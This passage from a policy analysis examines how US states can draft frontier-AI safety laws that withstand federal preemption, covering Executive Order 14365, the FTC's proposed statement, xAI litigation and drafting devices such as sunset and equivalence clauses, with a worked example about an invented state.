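Free speech is probably the bigger risk. Governor Hochul vetoed New York's AI accuracy-warning bill in November 2026, though the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. WXXI News reports that she objected because it would have put the warning on artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds. One sponsor, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, thought he and Hochul might disagree only about how to require disclosure, and he hopes for a compromise in 2027.

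The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, explains that a single rule for all AI is risky because people use the same models for protected speech and for things that are not speech. A frontier bill can avoid Hochul's objection by not regulating the model's answers.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump's December 2025 order can't displace a state law, but it can add to the legal costs of passing one. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), lets the Justice Department's litigation task force argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department formed a separate AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement.

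The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, a deadline that fell on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Colorado's AI Act is the only state law the order names, but the disclosure criterion could put a frontier AI law on the list.

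Federal money is the most direct pressure. Under a federal broadband program, states with listed laws are to lose their non-deployment funds, which pay for things other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from a state unless it made a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it had the money. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could challenge a condition that Congress never authorized, but it might go without the money during the lawsuit.

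Before voting, legislators should ask their budget office which grants are at stake and decide who may suspend the law. A governor short of money might stop enforcing it in exchange for a grant. A legislature that objects to this can reserve the decision for itself.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends. A state law that pushes a company to do so would then conflict with federal law. The commission's example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

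Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argues that the statement makes no real case for preemption and mostly sets out an aggressive theory of the commission's power over AI companies. Even if that theory were sound, it would barely affect a frontier law, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't change any answer a model gives. A framework might lead a developer to block requests for help with hacking, but the proposed statement does not prohibit limits meant to prevent cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

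### What courts have decided

Courts have decided very little. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the April 2026 order that stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI Act. The state agreed not to enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and the legislature replaced the act before any ruling came.

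The Colorado case would also have been a poor test of the executive order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. A frontier law has no such exemption. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

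Minnesota did better against xAI in a different kind of case. It banned AI tools that turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed. Because the ruling was based largely on timing, other states can't use it to predict how a court would treat a duty to disclose.

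### Drafting a law that can give way

A state that copies another state's definitions and deadlines lets developers reuse documents they already have. MultiState suggested in 2025 that aligned laws in California and New York could be stronger against preemption challenges. That is plausible in a lawsuit about the burden of differing rules, but alignment would not protect the laws from a federal statute, because Congress can override state laws whether or not they match.

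The state should copy the text of California's law as it stands on a fixed date. If its law adopted California's future amendments automatically, California's legislators would be writing another state's rules, and some state courts would treat that as an unlawful transfer of legislative power. The state can still add compatible duties, such as a shorter reporting deadline.

SB 53 has a limited equivalence clause. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance on incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent" to the state's requirements or stricter (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer can then declare that it will comply with the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones.

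The clause covers incident reports but not safety frameworks, and the office can choose not to designate anything. A new state law could extend equivalence to frameworks and audits and give the office 90 days to decide after a federal rule appears. Each duty should be compared separately, since a federal law might require strict audits but allow slow reporting. If the state accepts federal guidance that no federal agency enforces, it should treat breaking the guidance as breaking the state law. Otherwise a developer could opt into the guidance and ignore it without penalty.

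**Local rules.** SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk, much as a federal ceiling would override California's. The override reaches back to January 1, 2025, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. That was almost nine months before Newsom signed the act, so a city could not escape it by rushing to pass a rule before the signing. Congress could set a similar cutoff for states. A state that copies this clause gives developers one rule within its borders but gives up local experiments like New York City's. The state also slightly weakens its own objection if Congress later overrides it, though it can reply that it replaced the local rules with duties of its own.

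A **sunset clause** gives the law an end date, which forces a later legislature to look at it again. Three years is a sensible length because legislators can read two years of reports before they vote. The date also has to fit the state's legislative calendar. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a three-year Texas law that expired at the end of 2030 would need renewal in spring 2029, with only one year of evidence. The drawback is that a sunset clause favors opponents, because the law ends unless supporters pass it again.

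**Power to update the threshold.** Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 because an agency can only recommend changes in a yearly report. The group wants a federal law that lets agencies set binding standards through a formal process. A state could take a smaller step by letting its regulator raise or lower the compute threshold after public notice, within limits of, say, 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The limits would help the delegation of power survive in court and keep the regulator from extending the law to small companies. But if only one state lowered its threshold, some developers would have duties only in that state.

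**Severability.** Legislatures use a severability clause to tell courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. It works only if the remaining parts make sense alone. Suppose a court holds that the state can't make developers publish their risk assessments. A separate section on confidential incident reports would survive, but not if it applied only to risks "identified in the published assessment". An appeals court could unblock part of California's children's design code because its rules are separable.

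Brookings describes SB 53's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. A state would probably get more from this approach by setting a date for the next decision. For example, the law could require the regulator to recommend, after two years of reports, whether the legislature should add mandatory audits. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets no end date for the state's yearly incident reports, but the legislature does not have to act on them.

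### Waiting with a plan

A state might reasonably wait if its law would only repeat what California already requires, or if it lacks the staff to enforce one. It can still do several useful things while it waits.

A state can pass a law that takes effect only if Congress doesn't act by a set date. The text might read: "This act takes effect on February 1, 2029, unless federal law by then requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks." The Congress elected in November 2026 ends in January 2029, so this date gives it a full term to act. Companies would know the state's requirements two years ahead and wouldn't have to comply until then.

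The condition has to describe federal duties. If it says only "until Congress acts," a moratorium with no safety rules could cancel the state law. The legislature should also name an official, such as the attorney general, to certify whether Congress has met the condition. A date is safer than a condition that depends on other states. Connecticut's food-label law could not take effect until enough neighboring states acted, and too few had done so by the time Congress overrode it. The main drawback of a conditional law is that the state has no protection before the date. Such a law also gives companies a reason to seek a weak federal law that just satisfies the condition.

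The state can set conditions on its own purchases. It might buy AI services only from developers that publish a safety framework and promise to report serious incidents to it. The Supreme Court generally doesn't apply the limit on burdening interstate commerce when a state acts as a buyer. But in 1986 the Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. Conditions should therefore concern the safety of what the state is buying.

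Purchasing is also fairly safe politically. Executive Order 14365 directed White House advisers not to propose overriding state procurement rules, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve them. But the order did not exempt procurement from the task force or the funding condition. The larger weakness is that states have little bargaining power. A state that spends $20 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is $10 billion provides 0.2 percent of that revenue. The developer will probably send a document it already has, but it won't delay a model. Many agencies also buy AI inside another company's software, so the contract has to require the seller to get the documents from the developer.

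A small reporting office can build expertise before the state has a law to enforce. Two or three specialists could compare the frameworks that developers publish for California, take tips from employees and study California's first incident summary in 2027. They could not compel reports, and they might not see the ones California receives. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text on Counsel Stack. It is unclear whether that phrase includes another state's agency, so the office could start by asking California.

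Finally, an attorney general can enforce existing consumer law. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, without needing a new AI statute. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports their core claim that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

This could work with another state's disclosure law. If a developer publishes a framework to satisfy California and then ignores it, an attorney general elsewhere could argue that the framework misled customers in her state. The FTC's proposed statement may help her, because under it an AI company deceives customers if it leads them to expect one thing and does another. But consumer law can't make a silent company disclose anything, and it fits poorly when the danger comes from a model that only the developer's staff use.

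### A worked example: the state of Franklin

Suppose an invented state, Franklin, passes a frontier law in spring 2027. It copies SB 53's framework duty and New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A developer can satisfy any duty by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028 and expires at the end of 2030 unless the legislature renews it.

Now suppose Congress passes a federal law at the end of 2028. Its duties begin on January 1, 2030, and include a similar framework and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. If it sets a ceiling, the ceiling applies as soon as the law passes. The table shows which rules a developer in Franklin would have to follow.

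| | No federal law | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Franklin's law | Franklin's law | Franklin's law |
| 2029 | Franklin's law | Franklin's law | No state or federal frontier duties |
| 2030 | Franklin's law | One federal framework satisfies both laws; Franklin's 72-hour deadline still applies | Federal law only |
| 2031 | Nothing from Franklin unless it renews | Federal law, plus the 72-hour deadline if Franklin renews it | Federal law only |

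If there is no federal law, the sunset is the main danger. Franklin's law could expire in 2031 because a committee ran out of time, and models will probably be more capable by then than in 2028. Franklin would then depend on other states to enforce the framework duty.

If the federal law sets only a floor, the clauses work as intended. The federal framework replaces the state one without a new vote or a lawsuit. The state's 72-hour reporting deadline stays in force because the federal 15-day deadline is too slow to count as equivalent. In 2030 the legislature can drop the framework section and decide whether the faster reports are worth keeping.

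With a ceiling, the equivalence clause does nothing in 2029, because developers have no federal duty to meet yet. Franklin can't fix this in its own statute, but it can ask its members of Congress to delay the ceiling until federal duties begin.

Franklin's law could reach its sunset while a temporary federal ceiling is still in force. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the three-year freeze in the House draft of June 2026 covered creating state laws as well as enforcing them. If a similar ceiling ran from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, Franklin's law would expire a year before the ceiling ended, and a court might treat renewing it during the ban as creating a new law. Franklin should therefore write the law so that its three years stop running while federal law prevents enforcement. The law would then return in 2032 with two years left.

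### How each course goes wrong

| Choice | How it fails | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Amendments create a different law under the same name | A committee rewrites who is covered or what counts as an incident |
| Equivalence clause | The state accepts a weaker federal rule | The regulator approves federal guidance without comparing the duties |
| Sunset clause | The law lapses by neglect, or the legislature renews it without review | Nobody has scheduled a hearing or an evaluation a year before the end date |
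| Power to update | Companies persuade the regulator to raise the threshold until it covers almost nobody | The number of covered developers falls while more companies build frontier models |
| Disclosure first | Reports arrive and nobody uses them | The regulator has no staff with technical training after the first year |
| Conditional law | The legislature keeps moving the date | A bill delays the start without naming a federal bill that is close to passing |
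| Purchasing conditions | Agencies exempt the products they most want | Most large AI contracts carry a waiver |
| Reporting office | It becomes a website with an address for complaints | It has published no analysis by the next budget |
| Consumer law | Cases deal only with chatbots, and frontier risk gets no attention | The attorney general has assigned nobody to read the safety frameworks |

A state can also wait without choosing any of these. Its leaders say they are watching Congress, but they set no date and hire nobody. A legislator can check for this by asking the governor's office what the state will do if Congress has passed nothing by February 2029, and who is preparing to do it.
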